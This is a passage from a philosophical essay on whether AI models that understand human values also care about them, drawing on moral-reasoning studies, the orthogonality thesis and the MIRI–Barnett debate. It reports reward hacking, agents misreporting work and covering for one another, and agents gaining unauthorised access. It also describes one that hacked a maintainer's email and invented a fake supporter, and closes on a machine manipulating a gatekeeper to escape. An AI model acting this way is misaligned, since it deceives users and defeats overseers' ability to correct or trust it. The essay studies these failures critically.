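Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points were more specific than MoReBench's instructions allow. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these points in more general terms and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes, the average score for the models' original analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the old points were probably unfair, but a general point is also easier to satisfy by accident. Gemma 3, with only four billion parameters, satisfied 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten points that counted in a model's favour, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 with 3,956. A test on which such different models score alike gives little evidence about whether understanding grows with capability. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the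 right reasons.

### From reasons to a choice

Someone who understands a reason can also draw the conclusion it supports. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the justifications that 13 models gave with the choices they made in six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. The researchers had other AI models sort more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Reasoning at stage 1, the lowest, is about avoiding punishment, at stage 4 about rules and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles such as universal rights.

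About 86 per cent of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6, compared with only about 20 per cent of people's. Each model also reasoned at nearly the same stage in every dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suggest that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

I don't find the uniformity very damaging. Two answers can both appeal to principles but to different ones, and an ethics professor would probably reason at a high stage in all six dilemmas too. Stage 4 isn't the mark of real understanding just because most adults reason at that stage.

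The mismatches between the models' justifications and their choices are more troubling. Across all the models, the two were fairly closely related, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly invoked high principles and then made a choice that fitted a lower stage of moral development. Imitation could easily explain this, since a model might learn how ethicists talk and what people choose without connecting the two. The scoring could also explain some of it, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions. In one dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. He might refuse because he fears prison or because he believes another patient has an equal right to the drug, so his refusal alone doesn't show which stage his reasoning fits.

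Larger models showed slightly higher stages of moral reasoning, but size accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Capability may have helped more with consistency, since the largest models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, were the most consistent.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoid the problem of classifying reasons by looking only at what models do. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, a technical-support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost. They worded each situation five ways and raised the stakes in five steps. The extra cost of the plan, for example, rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each combination 100 times.

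A model that understood the situation should ignore the wording and respond consistently to the stakes. To measure the response to the stakes, Libert and colleagues divide the overall change in a model's choices, from the lowest stakes to the highest, by the total of all the changes along the way. Suppose an agent recommends the plan 90, 60, 30, 10 and then 40 per cent of the time as the cost rises. The overall change is 50 points and the total is 30 + 30 + 20 + 30 = 110, so the agent scores about 0.45. One that never reversed direction would score 1. (The actual measure also allows for chance.)

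The models did well on this, scoring at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan 96 per cent of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2 per cent of the time when it was half the pension. But changing only the wording also shifted how often the models took an action. The largest shift was more than 50 percentage points for eight of the nine models, and it reached 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

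These are each model's worst results, so the wording usually mattered less. The study also didn't compare the models with people, whose answers can depend on the order of questions. But a change of 99 points means the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Someone who understood why the action was right or wrong wouldn't do that, because the reasons were the same both times.

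Each dilemma also had versions with added information that settled it. In one of the jobs, an agent had to decide whether to answer a customer's questions about data policies directly or refer them to a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered directly in the unsettled versions, which is defensible. But it often still did so after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online, which removed the case for answering directly. GPT-5.4 got all the settled versions of this job right, even though its choices in the unsettled ones were erratic.

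This tests whether a model draws the right conclusion in similar cases, and imitation explains the failures better than the successes. If a model has learned which words tend to go with which verdicts, rewording a case could easily change its answer. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models have stable policies that the wording obscures or have none. A high score doesn't prove understanding either. Several smaller models did very well in a job involving a chemical leak because they consistently did what an engineer asked, however high the stakes, and changed course when new information settled the matter. A fairly simple rule could produce that behaviour, which may be why the overall scores don't rise with capability. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, scored 0.68, while GPT-5.4 came last with 0.53.

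### Moral concepts inside the models

A model's answers don't directly show what produced them, so some researchers look at its internal activity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven base models and the seven assistants made from them. They looked for five of the concerns in moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty. To find care, they averaged a model's internal activity over short scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. By this measure, the further a new text moves the model's state in that direction, the more it has to do with care.

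In all seven base models, all five directions helped identify Reddit posts that people had labelled as expressing the relevant concern, though some did only slightly better than chance. The models had therefore learned these distinctions before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others. This supports the idea that a predictor with limited memory will form compact representations of what people care about. Larger models didn't consistently have clearer representations, and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, one of the smallest in the study, had the clearest overall.

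Yu and colleagues then changed the models' internal states directly. Shifting a model's state in the direction for loyalty, for example, made it rate loyalty as more important on a moral questionnaire, and shifting it the other way had the opposite effect. The answers changed roughly in proportion to the size of the shift in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. The models' moral vocabulary is therefore connected to internal structures that can change their answers.

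But this doesn't show that a model ordinarily answers for the reasons it gives. If a lawyer reminds a juror of the victim's children and the juror's vote changes, this shows that sympathy can sway the juror, but not that it decided the juror's earlier votes. Freire and colleagues likewise warn that a model may not properly use information that researchers can find in its internal states. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the relevant considerations.

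All six of Hills's abilities probably require having the concepts, though having them isn't itself one of the six. A good imitator would need the concepts too. For example, a novelist who finds honour ridiculous must still know what honour demands to write a convincing duellist.

### A test that an imitator should fail

To separate understanding from imitation, a test should use new cases, change their relevant features one at a time, and check the model's explanations against what changed its answers. Checking the explanations is the most neglected part. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning, cites Aaron Snoswell and colleagues' review of studies that assess models' justifications. These studies typically check the justifications for consistency or ask people to rate them, but don't test whether the reasoning supports the final decision.

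The program that imitates the woman's dead friend would make a good new test case, especially alongside the letter in which the friend released her from the promise if her health failed. Suppose the woman is now seriously ill, and the program has also told her she may stop. Researchers could ask a model many times whether she is free to give up the garden, removing or changing one detail at a time. Deleting the letter should change the model's answers a lot, deleting the program's message should change them little, and moving the conversation from Monday to Tuesday should not change them at all.

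Suppose that in 95 per cent of runs the model's verdict is that she is free to stop, and that the letter always appears in its explanation. If deleting the letter lowers the figure only to 90 per cent, while deleting the program's message lowers it to 20, the verdict depended mostly on the message, even though the letter was a good reason for it.

Researchers would have to choose the starting case carefully, because reasons depend on one another. If the woman is well, the letter doesn't release her from the promise, so adding or deleting it should change nothing. Sometimes either of two reasons is also enough on its own. If the promise was to end when the house was sold, and it has been sold, she is free to stop with or without the letter. A model that understood this might mention the letter and still give the same verdict after researchers deleted it. To find out whether the letter counted,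 they would have to delete the sale as well.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes questioning each step of a model's argument as another check. If the model's answer is that the letter releases the woman, someone could ask for evidence that the friend wrote the letter, or whether the illness is the kind she had in mind. A model that had only copied the form of the argument should have trouble defending the individual steps, although one trained on enough debates might copy the defence too. Changing the case and asking again would then be a better test than continuing the discussion.

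People should take the same test, because they also give reasons that aren't their real ones, as Fred did when he said he wanted to kill Steve for hurting people. Without their results, we couldn't tell whether a model that failed one check in ten understood promises worse than the average adult. Each new generation of models would also need new cases, because models may learn the answers to published ones in training, and their scores could then rise only because they had seen the test before.

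## Understanding human values without caring about them

A machine might be able to explain exactly what would release the woman from her promise and still pave over the flower beds to save money. Knowing why promises matter doesn't obviously make a machine give them any weight in its own choices. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". Kantian philosophers would object that a mind that understood enough would come to want what is worth wanting.

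### The orthogonality thesis

Hinton's remark is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent could, for example, be far cleverer than any person and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

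Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal, just as a better satnav can find better routes to a hospital or to a bank that the driver intends to rob.

The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth about promises and still lack any desire to keep them. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A machine could have a stronger desire that overrode those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might even be so unlike us that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

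The thesis says "almost any" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind has no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. It could be true even if every superintelligence ever built were kind. To estimate what a particular machine will want, we need to know how its makers built it. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. Language models have made that comparison less obvious, because training on human writing gives them much humanlike behaviour.

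A machine that already has a goal has a reason to keep it. If someone offered the woman a pill that would stop her caring about her promise, she would probably refuse, because she would foresee the garden going to ruin. A machine whose goal is to count sand would refuse to become kinder for the same reason.

Bostrom does describe one way in which intelligence could lead a machine to care about promises. A machine that nobody can trust will miss profitable deals, so it might rewrite itself to make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let its partners inspect the result. It would then really care about keeping its word. But it would have reason to do this only if its partners could check the change and had something to offer in return, and it would have no similar reason to care whether the woman kept her promises.

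### Too clever to misread us?

In a standard cautionary tale, programmers tell a machine to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought this tale was incoherent. He argued that a machine too confused to see that nobody meant the drip would also be too confused to know that a million amps would destroy its own circuits, so it could never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he calls it absurd that a machine smart enough to rewire human brains would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He considers working out what someone means and balancing conflicting aims to be part of intelligence, so engineers wouldn't have to add these abilities separately.

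Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered this argument in 2013. He imagined a man who asks a genie to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie knew what he meant, had the power to help and bore him no malice, but it didn't care.

Bensinger explains this by the order of events. Programmers give a goal to an early, fairly weak machine before they or the machine can say accurately what people value. The machine then improves itself to better achieve that goal. Eventually it understands human values better than its programmers do, but it already has its goal and uses what it learns about people to pursue it. The programmers can't ask the later machine how they should have built the earlier one. They also can't just tell the early machine to become friendly once it is clever enough, because it needs some criterion for "friendly", and if their criterion is slightly wrong, the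 machine will become something slightly different.

Better understanding wouldn't correct the machine's goal. Suppose the goal of the machine that manages the garden is to maximise the number of days a year on which a camera sees flowers. Real flowers would give 200 days. Plastic ones would give 365 if the woman believed they were a hardy new variety, but only 7 if she noticed and threw them out after a week. If the machine understood her poorly, its lie might have a 10 per cent chance of fooling her. Plastic flowers would then give an average of 0.1 × 365 + 0.9 × 7, or about 43 days, so it would plant real ones. If it understood her well enough to lie with a 90 per cent chance of success, plastic flowers would give an average of about 329 days, and it would deceive her. It would know what she wants, and would need that knowledge to lie to her convincingly.

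This answers Pinker, who objects to the idea of a machine that misunderstands what people want. Loosemore's argument is harder to dismiss if engineers can build a machine whose goal is to do what people mean, because the machine would then behave better as its understanding grew. Bensinger agrees that such a machine would be safe, but thinks that giving it that goal is the problem that needs to be solved.

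Language models have changed the order of events that Bensinger described. A base model learns a great deal about promises before post-training gives it anything like a goal. Its developers can use that knowledge while shaping its behaviour, for instance by having a model judge whether an answer respects what a user meant. This weakens the part of the argument about timing. But the developers still have to make the model act on what it knows, and they can reward only behaviour that they have a way to recognise.

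MIRI's researchers also compare such a machine with people who learn about evolution. Sexual desire spread through natural selection because it produced offspring, but people who learn this in a biology class don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They can understand the process that shaped them without adopting reproduction as their goal.

The comparison with natural selection is weak in one respect, because natural selection has no mind and so can't offer reasons. People have reasons for their values, and someone who understands those reasons might be moved by them, as nobody is by a fact about gene frequencies. A student who has worked only for grades may be a better comparison. She knows that her teacher wants her to love novels, and she could write a good essay about why they are worth loving. But if reading a summary will get her the same mark, she may not read the book.

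### What GPT-4 changed

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had long described both parts of the problem as hard, and that GPT-4 had shown the writers to be wrong about the first. The first part is to specify human values, by producing something that can rate how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person can. The second is to make a machine pursue the outcomes that rate highly. Barnett thinks GPT-4 largely achieves the first, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer.

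Barnett's evidence includes stories that MIRI's writers told. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Yudkowsky had imagined a man who wishes for his mother to be further from a burning building, and an explosion grants the wish by hurling her out of it. GPT-4 would recognise both outcomes as terrible. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI's writers had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand those values.

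Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. His stories were about how hard it is to get human wishes into a machine's preferences, because those wishes are complicated. A machine doesn't come to prefer something just because it can predict it. Soares likewise pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

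Others in the discussion debated how much of Barnett's argument still held after this. One suggested that a very short instruction, "ask GPT what is good", could now replace a very long description of human values. A defender of MIRI objected that "phone a random stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. But a machine could contain a language model and consult it at every step, whereas a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision.

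Soares's better objection is that answering ordinary moral questions is easier than specifying something a superintelligence could safely pursue. GPT-4 correctly answers that you should call for help if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. But a machine that searches for the best possible outcome will look for cases very unlike that one. Suppose it considers a million plans, and a model scores each of them. Ten plans are excellent and score 95. A hundred are disastrous, but the model mistakenly gives them 99. It scores the rest correctly, and lower. The model is right about 99.99 per cent of the plans, but the machine will choose a disastrous one. Accuracy on typical cases therefore doesn't show that a specification is safe to optimise.

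The two sides also meant different things by "human values". GPT-4 has learned most of what people say when asked about their values. But the phrase can also mean what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and giving an average person's answers is only a start towards that. Soares proposed testing this by training a model only on writing from before 1991, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it came up with an idea like Yudkowsky's by itself.

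Barnett seems right about the stories. A broom running on GPT-4 would stop when the cauldron was full, and few people in 2017 expected machines to understand ordinary instructions so well so soon. One of MIRI's writers conceded that they hadn't expected it either. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they had always treated caring as a separate problem, and GPT-4's answers are weak evidence about whether it cares about human values.

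### Knowing, telling and caring

Barnett relied on GPT-4's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. A machine that knew which outcomes were good might lie about them or stay silent, and then a developer who wanted a specification couldn't use its knowledge. There are therefore three separate claims: the machine knows what people value, it will tell us, and it cares.

A machine can know what people value without telling them, or tell them without acting on it. The machine that manages the garden might know that paving would break the woman's promise and hide its plan because it expects her to object. Or it might tell her, if she asks, that the paving would break her promise, and then order the concrete anyway. A large language model's good answers to moral questions are evidence that it knows what we value and that it will tell us, at least when little depends on the answer. They are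 much weaker evidence of how it will act.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides evidence that models can understand what people want without caring about it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as when a model told to make a program run faster tampers with the clock that times it. METR found that several developers' models, including OpenAI's o3, exploited bugs in its scoring code or undermined the set-up of a task instead of solving it. When asked, the models disavowed such methods and showed they knew that users didn't want them used. METR interprets this to mean that the models understood the users' aims but didn't share them. o3 has also cheated after being explicitly told not to.

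A model may cheat because it has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it in the middle of a difficult task. If that were the whole explanation, though, an explicit instruction not to cheat should have fixed the problem. A model that cheats may still give users' wishes some weight, but sometimes less than whatever drives it towards a high score.

The models that METR questioned at least admitted that cheating was wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that are less forthcoming. These agents could probably pass a written test on honesty, but on large and very difficult tasks, especially those that a program can't easily check, they often do sloppy or incomplete work while seeming to try to make it look good. When they cheat, their reports don't make it clear. Other AIs that continue the same project usually don't mention the cheating either,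 even to a user who would obviously want to know. The post suggests that this is partly because the earlier agent's write-up has convinced them.

### Models that want a high score

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control of the world within three years, and his reasons don't depend on AI misunderstanding people. According to the summary published with the lectures by Christiano and Wiblin, current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

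The summary adds that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. This could happen if a model has ten ways of cheating and its graders can recognise only six. Penalties would discourage those six, while the other four would still earn high scores. The model would learn more about what its graders can detect, which is useful knowledge about people, but it would not care any more about what they wanted.

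Christiano's examples come from safety tests. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his account of agents that cheated to do well in a computer security test. They manipulated logs, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. Field describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave a challenge to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and a human maintainer got in its way. The agent hid the evidence, hacked the maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and said the request was reasonable.

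The second case shows especially clearly how understanding people can serve a goal unrelated to what they value. To invent a fake user, the agent had to predict that a maintainer would trust a request more if someone else supported it. People reasonably give weight to such support because an independent person might notice a mistake. The agent exploited this trust by inventing a supporter who couldn't provide an independent check.

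It is less clear that these agents wanted high scores the way a person might want money. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to machines too, so an agent's behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. The agent may just have learned habits that earned high scores in training. Even if it wants a high score, it may want nothing more. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that an AI which seized control of its own grading might collect its reward and take no interest in controlling anything else. These are also striking cases from tests designed to find trouble, so we can't use them to estimate how often models behave this way.

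The people who trained these models were trying to make them helpful and honest, which makes the failures more worrying. But they also rewarded high scores on difficult tasks, so the failures don't show that it's impossible to train a machine to care. Christiano expects that fixing the flaws that models exploit and building better graders will help for the next few generations. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion itself. To find one, they would probably need to understand the problem very well, and people would have to trust them to report what they found.

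### Caring about the right thing

Most current models are polite and helpful, and usually do what people want, which many researchers take as a sign that training can make them care. Yudkowsky and Soares have rejected that inference since their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to the book, they argue that a model that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice. It may have quite different aims that lead to nice behaviour in the situations it has encountered so far.

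They also think that partly humanlike values could lead to terrible results. A superintelligence that shared all our values except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. One that liked preserving humans might want to change us first, just as people who love nature might remove the parasites if they could. Even a machine that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every request, including the first request to destroy humanity, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ten thousand years.

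A machine could go wrong in the same way with the woman's promise. It might give great weight to her keeping it, and alter her brain so that she never wants to stop gardening, or keep her alive and at work for centuries. It would care about something very close to what she cares about, but would leave out that her friend wanted the garden looked after by someone who chose to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build a machine that is motivated to do what we mean, without listing every human value. But they doubt that developers will manage this while racing each other and using today's methods, which grow models that nobody fully understands. They think it is even more important that a machine let people correct it after they discover a mistake.

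Their examples show that there are many ways to miss, but not that a miss is likely. A letter could be delivered to millions of wrong addresses, yet most letters arrive. The argument also requires that training be too imprecise, and the cheating models are some evidence that it is. However, a model that has learned people's concepts from their writing isn't choosing at random among the possible meanings of "free people getting what they want". If training does make the model care about that, there is some reason to expect it to settle on a meaning close to ours. How close it needs to be depends on how much power the model has and whether people can still correct it.

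### People who know and don't care

Psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, may show that people can understand morality without caring about it. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record. All three groups drew much the same distinctions. For example, they tended to think that killing one person to save several others was worse when done with one's own hands than from a distance.

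The title claims more than the experiment can show. The participants judged whether actions were permissible, which tests whether they can reach the usual verdicts but not whether they can explain them. The sample was also small. In 2012, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct harm in moral dilemmas.

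In an earlier experiment, published in 1995, James Blair asked offenders why certain acts were wrong and whether permission would make them acceptable. Most children think it would be all right to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but wrong to hit another child whatever the teacher said. Blair's psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of rule as holding regardless of permission, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than other offenders in their explanations. Blair suspected that they were condemning everything to make a good impression.

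Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reduced that temptation in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest, though those with the greatest emotional deficits did somewhat worse. Julia Marshall and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2018 review and found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement.

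The evidence therefore suggests that psychopathic people know what is usually judged right or wrong about as well as others do, but it doesn't show whether they understand the reasons equally well. The psychologist Robert Hare describes a man who had stabbed someone during a robbery. When asked whether he regretted it, the man said he had given his victim a break by not killing him. He clearly knew that killing is worse than wounding, but he thought he deserved credit for not killing his victim.

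If psychopathic people do understand less, this may be because people learn what is bad about cruelty partly by being upset when others suffer. A machine learns from text, so a lack of feeling wouldn't necessarily limit it in the same way.

Ethics professors are a milder case, and they can clearly give reasons for their moral views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). About 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance. The professors were reporting their own behavior, and most ethicists presumably care about morality to some degree.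 Still, a great deal of extra thought about what is right seems to have had little effect on what they did.

### Would full understanding bring caring?

Many philosophers accept motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If a man says that he ought to visit his sick mother but has never felt any inclination to go, we may doubt that he means it. Michael Smith adds that when a decent person changes their mind about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. Someone persuaded that they should vote for the other party normally wants to do so without needing a further reason.

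Even if internalism is true, a machine could avoid making judgements of that kind. It could judge only that people think the woman ought to keep her promise, and that they would regard illness as an excuse. R. M. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use of moral words, because the speaker reports other people's standards without adopting them. A machine could forecast people's behaviour and explain their reasons using moral words only in this way. Internalism would make it care only if becoming more intelligent also led it to adopt moral judgements as its own.

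Kant's moral theory offers an argument that a superintelligence would act morally. Kant thought that a rational agent must act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan would no longer work. A superintelligence would certainly see that, but it might reply that it can profit from being the exception. Kantians answer that making an exception of oneself is irrational. This is a plausible view of rationality, but being rational in this sense takes more than skill at achieving goals, since the liar may achieve his goals very well.

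In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers considered the hopeful possibility that an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". This would follow if full rationality brings morality, as Kant held, and if growing intelligence brings rationality. Chalmers said he sympathized more with Hume but couldn't be certain.

Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* adds that if Kant was right, rational minds that understood the universe could all come to share the same values, which might give no importance to humans. A machine that its builders had carefully made friendly could discover some higher purpose and reluctantly set humans aside. People might then be worse off than if Hume had been right and the machine had kept its original desires.

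A reader of that essay objected that Hume did allow knowledge to change desires. If you want to drink what is in your glass because you think it is gin, you will stop wanting to when you learn it is petrol, but you will still want gin. Knowledge changes what we want as a means to something else. The question about superintelligence is whether knowledge also changes what we want for its own sake.

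Bostrom replies to all such arguments that he defined intelligence more narrowly than rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and would schedule his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a superintelligence might be unable to grasp them fully and still be superb at prediction and planning.

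Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to this move in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* (2022). They argue that the usual case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass and outwit us concerns general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to ask whether goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving given goals. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only that skill will surpass us in general. They argue that a machine with intelligence like ours can question its goals, so the thesis no longer looks secure.

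This is a fair criticism of anyone who shifts from one meaning to the other. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at moral philosophy too. But a machine can be good at moral philosophy without acting on it, as the ethics professors show to some extent. A machine that evaluates whether its goal is worth pursuing needs a standard to judge it by. If it uses its present goal, the answer will usually be yes. If it uses a moral standard, it may conclude that its goal is bad, but it will change the goal only if it already gives some weight to that conclusion. So the danger requires a machine that can think about goals, including its own, but not one that refuses to do so. Müller and Cannon's argument would succeed if reflection alone could make a machine give weight to moral conclusions, which is what Kantians and Humeans disagree about.

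### Machines that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He meant that computers fail to understand because nothing matters to them, not that they understand us and are indifferent.

One of Haugeland's examples is Aesop's fable about a farmer whose son steps on a snake and dies of its bite. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, the snake attacks his animals, and eventually he brings it food and proposes that they forgive each other. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his dead son and the snake will never forget its tail. To get the point, a reader has to feel that a gift can't make up for some losses, and Haugeland thought that only someone with something to lose could feel that.

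Current language models can explain the fable well and could describe what would change if the farmer had lost a hat. If understanding means giving reasons and applying them to new cases, they seem to understand much of it. Haugeland could reply that they are repeating what people with children have written. His claim is more plausible about appreciating the fable, which may require having losses of one's own, than about understanding why the farmer couldn't forget.

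Even if Haugeland is right that understanding requires a stake in the world, a machine could meet his condition without caring about us, because what matters to it could be anything. The machine that counts sand has a project, and a storm could ruin years of its work, so it may meet the condition as well as a farmer does. It could even use its own setbacks to understand what a person's loss is like, and still take the beach where that person's house stands.

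If we defined full understanding of human values to include caring about them, an indifferent superintelligence would not fully understand us, but it would be no less able to predict us. There is a case for defining it that way, since we say that a man who laughs at a funeral doesn't understand. Two machines could differ in whether they gave the woman's promise any weight, and so in whether they would lie to her, yet have the same information about her. They could then make the same forecasts about whether she will go to the garden on Thursday, what excuse she would accept and which lie she would believe.

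Caring may still help a mind notice things, as a devoted nurse may notice a patient's distress before a bored one does. If so, an indifferent machine would predict us less well in subtle cases. But it could make up for this by modeling somebody who cares, as a novelist can work out what a devoted mother would do without loving the child. Language models already write convincingly in the voices of people who love and grieve. A machine could use such a model to predict how the gatekeeper would respond if it mentioned his sick daughter, and use the prediction to get out.
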